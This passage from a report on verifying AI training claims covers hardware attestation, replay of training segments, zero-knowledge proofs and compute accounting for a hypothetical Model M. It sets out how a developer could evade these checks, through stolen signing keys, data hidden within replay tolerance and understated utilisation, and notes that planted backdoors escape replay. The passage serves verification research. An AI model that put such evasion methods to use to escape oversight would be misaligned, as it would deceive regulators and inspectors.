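The argument against reports from the start of a run does not apply to the design by Chantasantitam and colleagues, because their program signs its hashes after the work is done. Another objection from Guo's team does apply to it. On Intel processors, the key that signs reports for outsiders sits in protected memory on the main processor. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such memory through side channels, which are indirect traces such as timing, and anyone who obtains the signing key can forge any report. Guo's team proposes an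 alternative, the exclave, which protects code from interference but holds no secrets. The one signing key stays in a separate security processor. This design needs a change to AMD's firmware that only AMD could make, so the team tested a substitute that they describe as slightly weaker.

### Cost and scale

The measured costs are low, and the models are small.

| System | Hardware | Largest training job shown | Added running time |
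|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator (Asokan) | Intel processor, no GPU | Small classifiers | Up to 0.32% |
| AICert (Aguirre and Millet) | GPU machines on Azure | Fine-tuning only | Not reported |
| PAL\*M, pre-training (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | One H100 | GPT-2, 124 million weights | About 0.01% with data in memory, under 6% with data on disk |
| PAL\*M, fine-tuning (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | One H100 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | About 0.2% with data in memory, 1.4% with data on disk |
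| ExclaveFL (Guo and colleagues) | Four machines with one H100 each | GPT-2, 124 million weights | About 11% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The PAL\*M figures leave out the overhead of the protected virtual machine because the baseline already had that protection. The ExclaveFL figure is relative to ordinary machines with no protection.

Hashing the data would not be the obstacle for Model M. Each record of 1,024 tokens took about 2.4 milliseconds to hash. If D had 15 trillion tokens, like the data for Llama 3, one pass would take about 36 million seconds of processor time, or two hours for each of the 5,000 chips in a 46-day run. Hashing also takes a smaller share of training time as models grow, because a larger model spends longer computing on each record while the hashing time stays the same.

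Training at this scale is hard to attest because it happens on thousands of chips at once. GPT-2's pre-training took less than seven hours on one GPU, while Model M's took about 5.6 million chip-hours, some 800,000 times as much. Chantasantitam's team suggests that each machine could sign for its share of the data and a verifier could combine the hashes, but leaves this, and how to handle corrupt machines, to future work. ExclaveFL did combine several machines, but its participants exchanged updates once per round, whereas the chips in an ordinary run exchange them at every step. When Gu and colleagues wrote in 2025, NVIDIA had also disabled protected mode for groups of connected H100s and planned further changes for the next generation, Blackwell.

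Interruptions to a training run also make hardware attestation harder, as they do build attestation, and nobody has published a test of a hardware attestation system on a run with hundreds of restarts.

### When the developer owns the machine

Trusted execution environments protect a customer's data on a rented server from the server's owner. The typical user is a bank that worries that the cloud company's staff might read its data. In verification, a regulator who has never been inside the building takes the bank's place, and the developer may own the building, the servers and the chips.

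The designs above are meant to withstand an attacker who controls all the ordinary software on the machine, as a dishonest owner would. They cover physical attacks much less fully. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude attacks on the memory connections and the physical swapping of GPUs. Guo and colleagues exclude the extraction of keys from a security processor because of the cost and expertise required. NVIDIA's design encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU to protect it from interception, but the H100 does not encrypt its own memory because NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip's package.

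These exclusions matter because physical attacks have become cheap. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Battering RAM defeated protections on Intel and AMD servers with parts costing about $50. The other two needed equipment worth less than $1,000. WireTap recovered the signing key from an Intel server, and TEE.fail did the same on newer machines, including ones with TDX. NVIDIA's GPU protection relies on TDX reports. All three attacks required physical access to the server. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix.

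For a bank, that reply is reasonable, because a large cloud company has little to gain from tampering with its own servers and a great deal to lose. But Model M's developer would have a reason to tamper, and weeks of undisturbed access to thousands of machines. It would not need to attack them all, because with one stolen key it could sign a report for a training job that never took place, and a verifier who accepts reports from any genuine processor would accept it. Chantasantitam's team used a proof tool to show that nobody can forge the evidence in its protocol, but the proof assumes that the hardware keeps its key secret.

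A verifier can make such an attack harder. It could keep a list of the developer's processors and reject reports from any others, so that a key stolen from a second-hand server would be useless. It could also require seals or cameras on the machines. The most practical step is probably to insist that the developer rent the hardware from a cloud company. The cloud company then holds the machines, and the developer supplies only the software, which the processor measures. To forge a report, the developer would need help from the cloud company or one of its staff. This protection is weaker if the cloud company has invested in the developer.

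### Whether rival states could trust the same chip

Relying on an attestation report also means trusting the chip maker. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD, all American companies, issue the certificates and publish the reference values. A European regulator may accept that, but a Chinese inspector who receives a report about an American data centre has to consider whether the US government could have asked one of them to issue a genuine certificate for a fake machine. An American inspector would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

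Baker and colleagues think that security features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any layer they examined, because the chip is best placed to record what it computed, but they list several unsolved problems. Inspectors would need a way to scan a finished chip and check that it matches the published design. Both sides would need to have examined open designs for secure boot and tamper resistance, and the makers of leading AI chips would have to adopt them. Inspectors would also need software that could identify a job even when the developer had disguised it. Chips already in data centres might have to be replaced.

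Other people working on treaty verification would give up on chips that both sides trust. A factory can sabotage a circuit by changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which leaves the layout unchanged and is extremely hard to see even under an electron microscope. In nuclear arms control, researchers have tried for about three decades to build measuring instruments that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple ones. These critics would have each side use devices it trusts and compare the results, sharing only simple optical parts that either side can take apart. Some of the devices would be network taps, which work without any support from the chip.

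The disagreement is partly about time. Baker's group does not claim that today's chips would satisfy an inspector. New features take years to get from a design into a data centre, and an agreement reached next year would have to cover the chips that developers already own, so the sceptics have the better argument about such an agreement. Over a longer period, the dispute depends on whether anyone can prove that a complex chip has no hidden flaw, which nobody has yet shown how to do.

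### What each verifier could rely on today

No verifier could use hardware attestation to check Model M's pre-training, because no published system covers training on thousands of chips. It also can't support a claim that something is absent, since a chip sends a report only when someone requests one, and a hidden cluster would send none.

A customer could use hardware attestation to check a model's identity, if the model fits on one GPU and the provider offers the service. Chantasantitam's team also attested answers, by having the measured program hash the weights it used. This prevents a provider from hashing the right file and then answering from a cheaper model. With attestation, one question to the 8-billion-weight Llama took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because of the hashing, but a session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227. The customer has to trust Intel, NVIDIA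 and whoever has physical access to the server. That is a modest requirement when a cloud company hosts another firm's model and a larger one when the developer hosts its own.

An EU regulator or an auditor with sufficient access could check exactly which examples went into Model M's fine-tuning step, which weights it started from and which weights it produced. The developer would need to run the step on one rented machine, with a program the auditor had read. The same method can attest how a particular set of weights scored on a particular test without giving the regulator the weights. The evidence about compute is limited. The measured program could sign the number of steps and the running time, which would support a total for that job, but the Commission's count also includes pre-training and the other work that contributed to the model.

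Illinois's auditors, who examine a developer's controls, could treat signed reports as some evidence that the developer protects unreleased weights from its own staff. This use fits the technology's purpose, because the developer and the auditor both want to catch a rogue employee.

A treaty inspector could not safely rely on hardware attestation for any of the nine claims. The owner would have a state's resources and permanent access to the hardware, and published attacks have defeated attestation with far less.

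## Re-running part of the training and cryptographic proofs of training

An auditor could expose the false log entry that hid two extra days of Model M's fine-tuning by rerunning the declared job from the recorded inputs. The resulting weights would not match the hash in the log. This test, called replay, doesn't depend on a special chip or on trust in the machine that did the original work. But the auditor needs the developer's data, code and weights, and enough computing power to repeat the job.

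A fine-tuning job is usually short enough to repeat in full, while pre-training is not. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined. For pre-training, the verifier therefore replays a sample:

1. The developer commits to the training transcript by publishing hashes of the data, the settings and every checkpoint.
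2. The verifier picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
3. The developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends of each segment, with the data and code for that stretch.
4. The verifier trains from the earlier checkpoint and compares the result with the later one.

If, before committing to its records, the developer knew which segments would be re-run, it could record those honestly and falsify the rest. The checkpoints must also include the optimiser's accumulated state, because the next weight update depends on that state as well as on the current weights.

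### Proof-of-Learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed re-running parts of training to settle disputes about who had trained a model, and to let customers check that a company they had paid to train one had done the work. The trainer saves the weights at successive points in the run, along with the settings, a record of which data items it used between those points, and signatures of those items. The verifier then re-runs selected stretches of the training.

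Two honest runs with the same inputs rarely produce exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept a result that is close enough. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a log as valid if every recorded set of weights lies within a fixed distance of the set the verifier computes.

Researchers soon found ways to forge proof-of-learning transcripts. One attack starts from weights that look random but already lie near the weights of a stolen model, so a short fake run can connect the two. Another invents or reorders training items so that each update pushes the weights in a direction the forger has chosen. Other researchers forged transcripts that supported false claims about the training data, though only for small networks. These attacks left the method insecure, as the title of *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) suggests.

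Jia and colleagues aimed to stop forgers who use less computing power than the original training took. That limit makes sense for a thief, who steals a model to avoid paying to train one. But a developer hiding data from a regulator has already paid for the training, and might spend much more to avoid being caught.

### Proof-of-Training-Data

Choi and colleagues designed their reply for this harder case. They take away the forger's freedom to choose by calculating the random seed from the data:

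seed = hash of (hash of item 1, hash of item 2, … hash of the last item, a random number that the developer picks)

The seed then fixes the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. If the developer later alters even one character of the data, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the order. The developer cannot craft items to push the weights in a particular direction, because it has to choose the data before it knows the weights at any step. Developers who add newer data partway through training, as Meta did with Llama 3, can compute a new seed for each batch of additions, provided the batch is large enough that nobody could find a convenient ordering by trial and error.

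The verifier first checks that the transcript starts from the weights that the seed produces and ends with the released weights. It then runs tests that take little compute on every segment. These include checking whether the model predicts the data it was supposedly just trained on better than other data, whether the loss on data held back from training changes smoothly, and whether the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments. The verifier replays every suspicious-looking segment and a few random ones. To judge a replay, it divides the distance between the replayed and recorded weights by the average distance the two versions moved during the segment. If both moved by 100 units and ended 2 units apart, the error is 0.02, and the verifier accepts it if honest repeats differ by that much.

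The researchers trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. They also ran some tests on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights from Pythia, a family of open models. Then they tried to cheat in the ways a developer might.

| What a dishonest developer does | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and the model shows no memory of the earlier data |
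| Invents checkpoints to fill the gap between two real ones | The model does not predict the data for those segments any better than other data |
| Skips part of the declared data | The loss tests flag the segment, and a replay would confirm it |
| Adds 50 per cent more data of the same kind to a segment, or 5 per cent of computer code | The weights move unusually far, and a replay ends somewhere else |
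| Adds a modest amount of data to a few segments | Nothing |
| Makes small changes directly to the weights | Nothing |

The reported 1.3 per cent of the original training compute covers only the loss tests. For every hundred training items, the verifier computes the loss four times, and each calculation takes about a third as much compute as training on one item, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%. Replaying just one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 run took another 5.6 per cent.

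The last two rows of the table matter most to customers and newspapers. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, because both can take very little data. They add that a developer might hide added data by temporarily training at a lower learning rate than it reports, which would make the suspicious weight changes smaller. The seed defence does not work for reinforcement learning, where nobody has the data beforehand. Choi and colleagues present the tests as a first proposal and do not claim to have proved them secure.

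### Why two chips disagree in the last digits

Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

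A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of threads. Types of GPU differ in how many computing units they have and how long their memory takes to respond, so they add the parts in different orders, which can change how the result is rounded. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, data order and random seed, and the weights drifted further apart as training went on. A verifier with different chips from the developer's therefore has to allow for some difference, and a forger can hide small changes within that margin.

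They calculate in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the disagreement. This fails when the two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if the developer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way in close cases. With these logs, all three GPU types produced identical weights for a 23-million-weight image classifier trained from scratch and for a fine-tuned GPT-2.

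When an honest re-run produces identical weights, the auditor can compare hashes instead of distances. The auditor repeats the whole run and builds a Merkle tree of its checkpoints. If the root of this tree differs from the developer's, the auditor and developer compare branches until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 10,000 checkpoints, this takes about 14 comparisons, and a judge can then settle the dispute by re-running one segment.

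The method would add a lot of time and storage to Model M's training. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long in the tests, which would stretch Model M's 46.3 days to between 56 and 65. The rounding log for one GPT-2 step, covering 512 tokens, took 18 megabytes. At that rate, the log for 15 trillion tokens would fill about 500 petabytes, and it would be larger per token for a larger model. The auditor needed only about 20 of the millions of logged decisions at each step, so much smaller logs may be possible, but nobody can yet predict which decisions the auditor will need. Srivastava and colleagues left training across many machines to future work.

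A less compute-intensive approach is to use the same type of chip for the replay and force it to add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports a 2026 test of this on eight H100s training a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Each step took 1.6 per cent longer with passages of 2,048 tokens and 8.2 per cent longer with passages of 8,192. Large runs often split single layers among the chips in a server, which the test did not do. The chips then constantly add up partial results, and the repeatable ways of doing so cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. The researchers expect the effect on total training time to be small but have not tested it.

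Exact comparison can also fail honest developers, because chips occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. This happens about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, according to estimates cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At that rate, Model M's run of 5.6 million chip-hours would contain between 56 and 560 faults. If the developer had saved 10,000 checkpoints, up to 5.6 per cent of the segments might fail an exact replay even if nobody cheated. A verifier can't distinguish a single fault from a deliberate change, so a developer who altered a few segments could blame the hardware.

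### How many segments to check

Sampling segments works like sampling entries from a developer's data inventory. If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier replays k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Suppose again that Model M's training run has 10,000 segments, each lasting about seven minutes on all 5,000 chips.

| False segments | Chance that 300 replays find one | Share of the run to replay for a 95 per cent chance |
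|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | Almost certain | 0.3% |
| 100 (1%) | About 95% | 3% |
| 10 (0.1%) | About 26% | 26% |
| 1 (0.01%) | About 3% | 95% |

Replay is therefore a good way to detect a large lie about compute. Suppose that Model M's run took 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer spread the undeclared 2 × 10²⁴ over a fifth of the segments. Replaying 21 random segments, about 0.2 per cent of the run, would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one false segment. The developer could instead put all the extra training into one segment, which sampling would probably miss. But the weights would change so much in that segment that the tests that need little compute should flag it.

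Small changes to the data are much harder to find. If the developer also trained on an undeclared 1,001st file, the same size as each of the 1,000 in D, and the model read it in one go, it would take up about ten segments. 300 replays would then have roughly a one in four chance of hitting one of them. If the developer instead mixed the file evenly through the whole run, undeclared data would make up only 0.1 per cent of every segment. The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 5 per cent of a segment. An addition fifty times smaller might well fall within the tolerance, though an exact replay would reveal it. A few altered web pages in a single segment would usually escape both kinds of replay because the verifier would seldom pick that segment.

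The verifier can raise its chances by choosing shorter segments, which take less compute to replay, but the developer then has to store more checkpoints. If Model M were the size of Llama 3 405B, one copy of the weights would take about 810 gigabytes, and 10,000 copies about 8 petabytes, not counting the optimiser's state. To avoid storing so much, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer re-run a segment chosen by the verifier and save checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks one of the resulting shorter segments and repeats the request until the segment is small enough to replay on its own machines.

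### Proving a calculation without showing the inputs

In a replay, the developer has to give the verifier its data and weights, which it may refuse to do. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then say whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is which colour.

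Cryptographers can construct such proofs for computer programs. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that checking a proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the calculation. They warn that people in the cryptocurrency industry often say "zero-knowledge" when they mean only that a proof is short. Model M's developer would want proofs that are short and private.

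For one training step, the developer would publish Merkle roots of the data and of the weights before and after the step. Software turns the step into a long list of equations between numbers. The developer computes a proof that it knows numbers that fit the published roots and satisfy every equation. The verifier checks the proof against the roots without seeing the numbers.

Producing a proof takes the developer a lot of computation, because every multiplication in the training step adds equations. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much work as the training, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. At that rate, a cluster like Model M's would need about 63,000 years. Existing systems also work in exact whole-number arithmetic, so they convert the model first, and the proof describes a slightly different calculation from the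 one the chips performed.

The largest steps that researchers have proved are correspondingly small. For training all of a model's weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite zkDL, a system for convolutional networks (often used to classify images) with tens of millions of weights. Srivastava and colleagues report that another system took 22 minutes to prove one step on 16 images for a simplified version of the image classifier VGG-11, with 10 million weights. Their own replay method took six seconds. For fine-tuning, a system called VeriLoRA proved one step on OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion weights, in about 250 seconds on one GPU. That step used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has yet proved the full calculation of weight updates for a language model in the arithmetic that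 GPUs use.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim to go further in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, with proofs that cover a whole LoRA fine-tuning run at 17 to 31 seconds per step. Their preprint also discusses Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping at length, which have little to do with its subject. A verifier should wait for someone else to reproduce the result before relying on it.

### A proposal to cut the cost

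Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the enormous overhead comes from the way earlier systems work, and that large-scale training can be proved with much less. Their design is for dense pre-training, in which the model uses all its weights for every token. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the training procedure, starting weights and data before the run, then hashes six intermediate results in every layer at every step during the run. Devices on the network between servers independently record the traffic, so that the developer cannot make up a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened.

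The auditor later picks steps and positions at random, using a secret seed whose hash it published before training. The developer recomputes each chosen step from saved weights and proves that the values at those positions match the published hashes and follow from the declared procedure. The proof also accounts for the GPUs' rounding, so it covers the calculation the chips actually performed.

A developer could also commit to a limit on training compute, such as 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Model M. Every proof would then include a running total, and the developer could not produce a valid proof for a step that took the total over the limit. The auditor would learn that the run stayed under the limit without seeing the model's design.

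The team estimates that all this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, and that a working prototype could be ready within about 36 months, by mid-2029. They had measured only part of the added cost when they published.

| Part of the estimate | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6 to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5 to 1.5% | Projected; an early version costs 1.6 to 3.3% |
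| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Projected |
| Proving one full step at the size of Llama 3 405B | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, about $14,000 | Projected from an assumed proving speed |
| All proofs for such a run | About $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Projected for one possible mix of checks |

If the early version of the hashing software were the best available, the total overhead would still be modest, at about 3 to 12 per cent. But nobody has built the system, and the figures for proofs depend on a guess at how many equations each multiplication needs. The team says this guess could be wrong by a factor of up to two.

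The comparison with 500,000-fold is also not direct, because the older figure is for a proof of the whole run, while the new design proves only a tiny sample. The team calculates that checking random positions makes the work for a single step roughly 100,000 times smaller, so most of the saving comes from checking less. Here too, the chance of catching a false result depends on how much was falsified and how much is checked. Testing 4,605 random positions in a result will almost certainly expose a developer who falsified 1 per cent of them. But if the developer falsified one step in a run of 100,000 and the auditor sampled 1,000 steps, the chance of catching it would be 1 per cent. The team calls its method "detection-grade" for this reason.

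The design does not cover several things that large developers do: training mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), reinforcement learning after pre-training, and training across several data centres. The network devices also cannot monitor traffic between chips inside one server. The team lists 13 open problems and considers proving the weight updates the riskiest. If that were impossible at a useful size, they would have to redesign the protocol.

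In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the finished weights and then proves how well the model predicts certain test passages, without proving anything about the training run. The work required therefore does not depend on how long training took. For the operations the paper covered, a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking it took less than half a second. A regulator could use this to confirm a test score for Model M without receiving the weights, but it would learn nothing about the data, the procedure or the compute, since a model trained on pirated books can achieve the same score.

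### What replay and proofs establish about Model M

Replay supports the procedure claim better than signed records do, because the verifier can check directly that the declared inputs lead to the declared result. Replay can establish that training started from random weights, and an auditor who repeats the whole fine-tuning step can rule out the two undeclared days. It can also help rule out large errors in the run total. Replay can test the inclusion claim too. Suppose engineers skipped 40 of D's 1,000 files after a restart, and the model was reading the files in order. About 4 per cent of the segments would be false, and 74 random replays would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

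Replay supports the exclusion and exhaustiveness claims only for large amounts of data. A newspaper whose articles make up a few thousand pages of D would do better to have someone search the disclosed files, with replay giving some assurance that those files are the ones the developer used in training. Neither replay nor proof supports the claim about concealed behaviour, since an accurate replay would reproduce any hidden response to a trigger phrase that the model had learned from the data.

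Few verifiers could do this work today. A customer has neither the data nor the chips. An auditor or regulator with legal access could replay 300 of Model M's segments with about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or a day and a half on the original cluster. A treaty inspector would need a cluster that both states trusted and that was cut off from outside networks, so that the developer could load its files without risking theft. If the zero-knowledge design worked, it would suit inspectors better, since the developer could keep its data and weights on its own premises. But the inspectors would have to trust the devices on the network.

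Neither method can reveal an undeclared run, because the verifier can only choose segments from the transcript that the developer supplies. If the developer trained another model on a second cluster, none of Model M's checkpoints would depend on that run, and every replay would succeed. Even a secret run that did affect Model M could go unnoticed. The developer might train a larger model in private, have it write a tenth of the text in D, and truthfully declare all that text as training data. The seed, the starting weights and all 10,000 segments would pass every test, and the transcript would not record the computing power used to train the larger model.

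## Measuring computing power from outside

A secret training run leaves nothing in Model M's transcript, but it still uses chips, electricity and people's time, some of which outsiders can measure. They can often use published information alone to check whether the total computing power declared for a run is plausible. Finding undeclared runs is much harder, because the verifier has to account for every chip the developer could have used.

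### Two ways to calculate a run total

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two methods. The first starts from the hardware, and Model M's developer used it to arrive at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

The second starts from the model's design and its data:

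compute = 6 × active weights × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per weight for each token. The model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to read a token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. Only active weights count, so the result for a mixture-of-experts model is much lower than its total size suggests. The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of the passages, but the error is usually small. For Llama 3 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

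Suppose Model M has 89 billion weights, all active, and D contains 15 trillion tokens. The second method then gives 6 × 8.9 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches the declared total.

Utilisation is the hardest input to check in the first method. Language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent, so an outsider who knew only Model M's chips and running time could place the total anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵. At 55 per cent, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's threshold. The 30 per cent error that the European Commission tolerates would also be enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

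The number format also matters because chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If Model M's developer had trained in 8-bit and reached 40 per cent of the higher peak speed, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵. A verifier therefore needs to know which peak speed a declared utilisation refers to.

Agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers usually calculate utilisation from the number of tokens their chips process per second. Both methods then depend on the token count. If Model M's developer had really trained on 20.6 trillion tokens at 55 per cent utilisation, it could declare 15 trillion tokens and 40 per cent, and both methods would give the same false total. The comparison is more useful when the verifier gets utilisation from another source, such as timing a short re-run on the same type of chip.

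Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both estimates and treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. Smaller gaps are weak evidence, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some inputs. They acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs. They prefer that regulators use the hardware method, which works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design.

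### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) gave enough figures in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 for outsiders to use both methods. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips.

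- From the design and data: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- From the hardware at full speed: 2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Implied utilisation: 3.3 ÷ 9.5 ≈ 35 per cent

That figure is believable. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training on H800s. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit, where the H800's peak is higher, and its utilisation measured against that peak is about 23 per cent.

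The check would expose a large lie about GPU-hours. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of the hours, the chips would have had to run at more than three times their 16-bit peak. But any figure between about 1.5 million and 4.6 million hours would have implied a utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent, so the check can't confirm the reported 2.664 million. DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone can count the active ones, but only the company's own statement supports the token count. If that count is false, the FLOP total is wrong too.

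*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted the figures, and compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, including fine-tuning and other later stages, with 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Llama uses 405 billion weights for every token, about eleven times as many as V3, and both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the second method predicts nearly all of the elevenfold difference in GPU-hours.

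DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million for V3 by multiplying its GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. People who doubted that a company could develop such a model for under $6 million were questioning the total development cost, which neither formula can check because neither has an input for experiments.

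Denain and Wu estimated how large the missing part usually is. They compared the cost of final training runs with all spending on research computing at three companies, using stock-exchange filings for two of them.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

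If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its research computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. This estimate is rough because the shares come from three companies and cover a year of work on several models. They are also shares of spending rather than FLOP, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs.

### Closed models in 2026

Outsiders can't do the DeepSeek calculation for most leading models, because developers don't publish the number of weights or tokens, or how many chips they used and for how long. Estimates then depend on guesses. For Hailuo 02, a video model from MiniMax, Denain and Wu put the training cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a middle estimate of $18 million.

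Estimating a developer's whole supply of chips is easier, because it leaves larger traces in contracts and power use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the institute's method, which converts different chips into the equivalent number of H100s. OpenAI disclosed that it was using an estimated 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to convert this into about 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing is 1.64 million.

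The evidence for other companies is thinner. The 2025 estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity its rival had. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI offers several explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, without settling on one. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimates about 1 million to 2.5 million H100s. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses.

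Outsiders can't use these figures to detect an undeclared run. The low and high estimates for OpenAI differ by about 940,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips could do 10²⁵ FLOP in under eight hours. The figures are also for the end of 2025, and OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025.

Regulators could also try to estimate compute from a model's test scores, because models trained with more compute usually do better. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models declared well below the threshold. But the method can be unreliable. A regulator who assumed that DeepSeek-V3 needed as much compute as Llama, because their scores were similar, would have overestimated V3's compute by a factor of about 11. The method is more useful for choosing which developers to question than for deciding whether one has broken the rules.

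### Compute accounting

To show that it made no undeclared run, a developer has to prove a negative. Compute accounting replaces this with a sum. In Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the steps are as follows:

1. The verifier establishes which chips the developer has.
2. The developer lists what each chip did and when.
3. The verifier checks the list, for example by re-running a sample of the declared jobs.
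4. The verifier subtracts the confirmed chip-hours from the total and asks whether those left over would be enough for a forbidden run.

Model M's cluster of 5,000 chips provides 43.8 million chip-hours a year. The table shows how many of these a hidden run would need to reach each of three limits at 60 per cent utilisation, the top of the usual range. The first limit is the EU's threshold, treated here as if it were a ban. The other two are the upper and lower limits in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

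| Size of hidden run | Chip-hours needed | Share of the cluster's year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.6 million | 10.6% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 463,000 | 1.1% |
| 10²² FLOP | 4,630 | 0.01% |

An inspector enforcing the middle limit would therefore have to account for about 99 per cent of the cluster's chip-hours, including those used for experiments, repairs and answering customers, and those when chips sat idle. Pre-training takes only 5.6 million chip-hours, or 13 per cent of the year's total.

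A developer could hide work by understating how fast its chips ran. Suppose Model M's chips actually reached 55 per cent utilisation. The declared training would have taken 33.7 days, but the developer could declare 46.3 days at 40 per cent and spend the other 12.6 days on a secret run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The list would show no gap, and re-running segments would produce the right weights. To catch this, the inspector would need to know how fast the declared job could have run. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best possible utilisation as an unsolved problem. They also want tests that detect declared code and data designed to pass a partial re-run when the developer has not done the full job.

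### Snapshots of the weights

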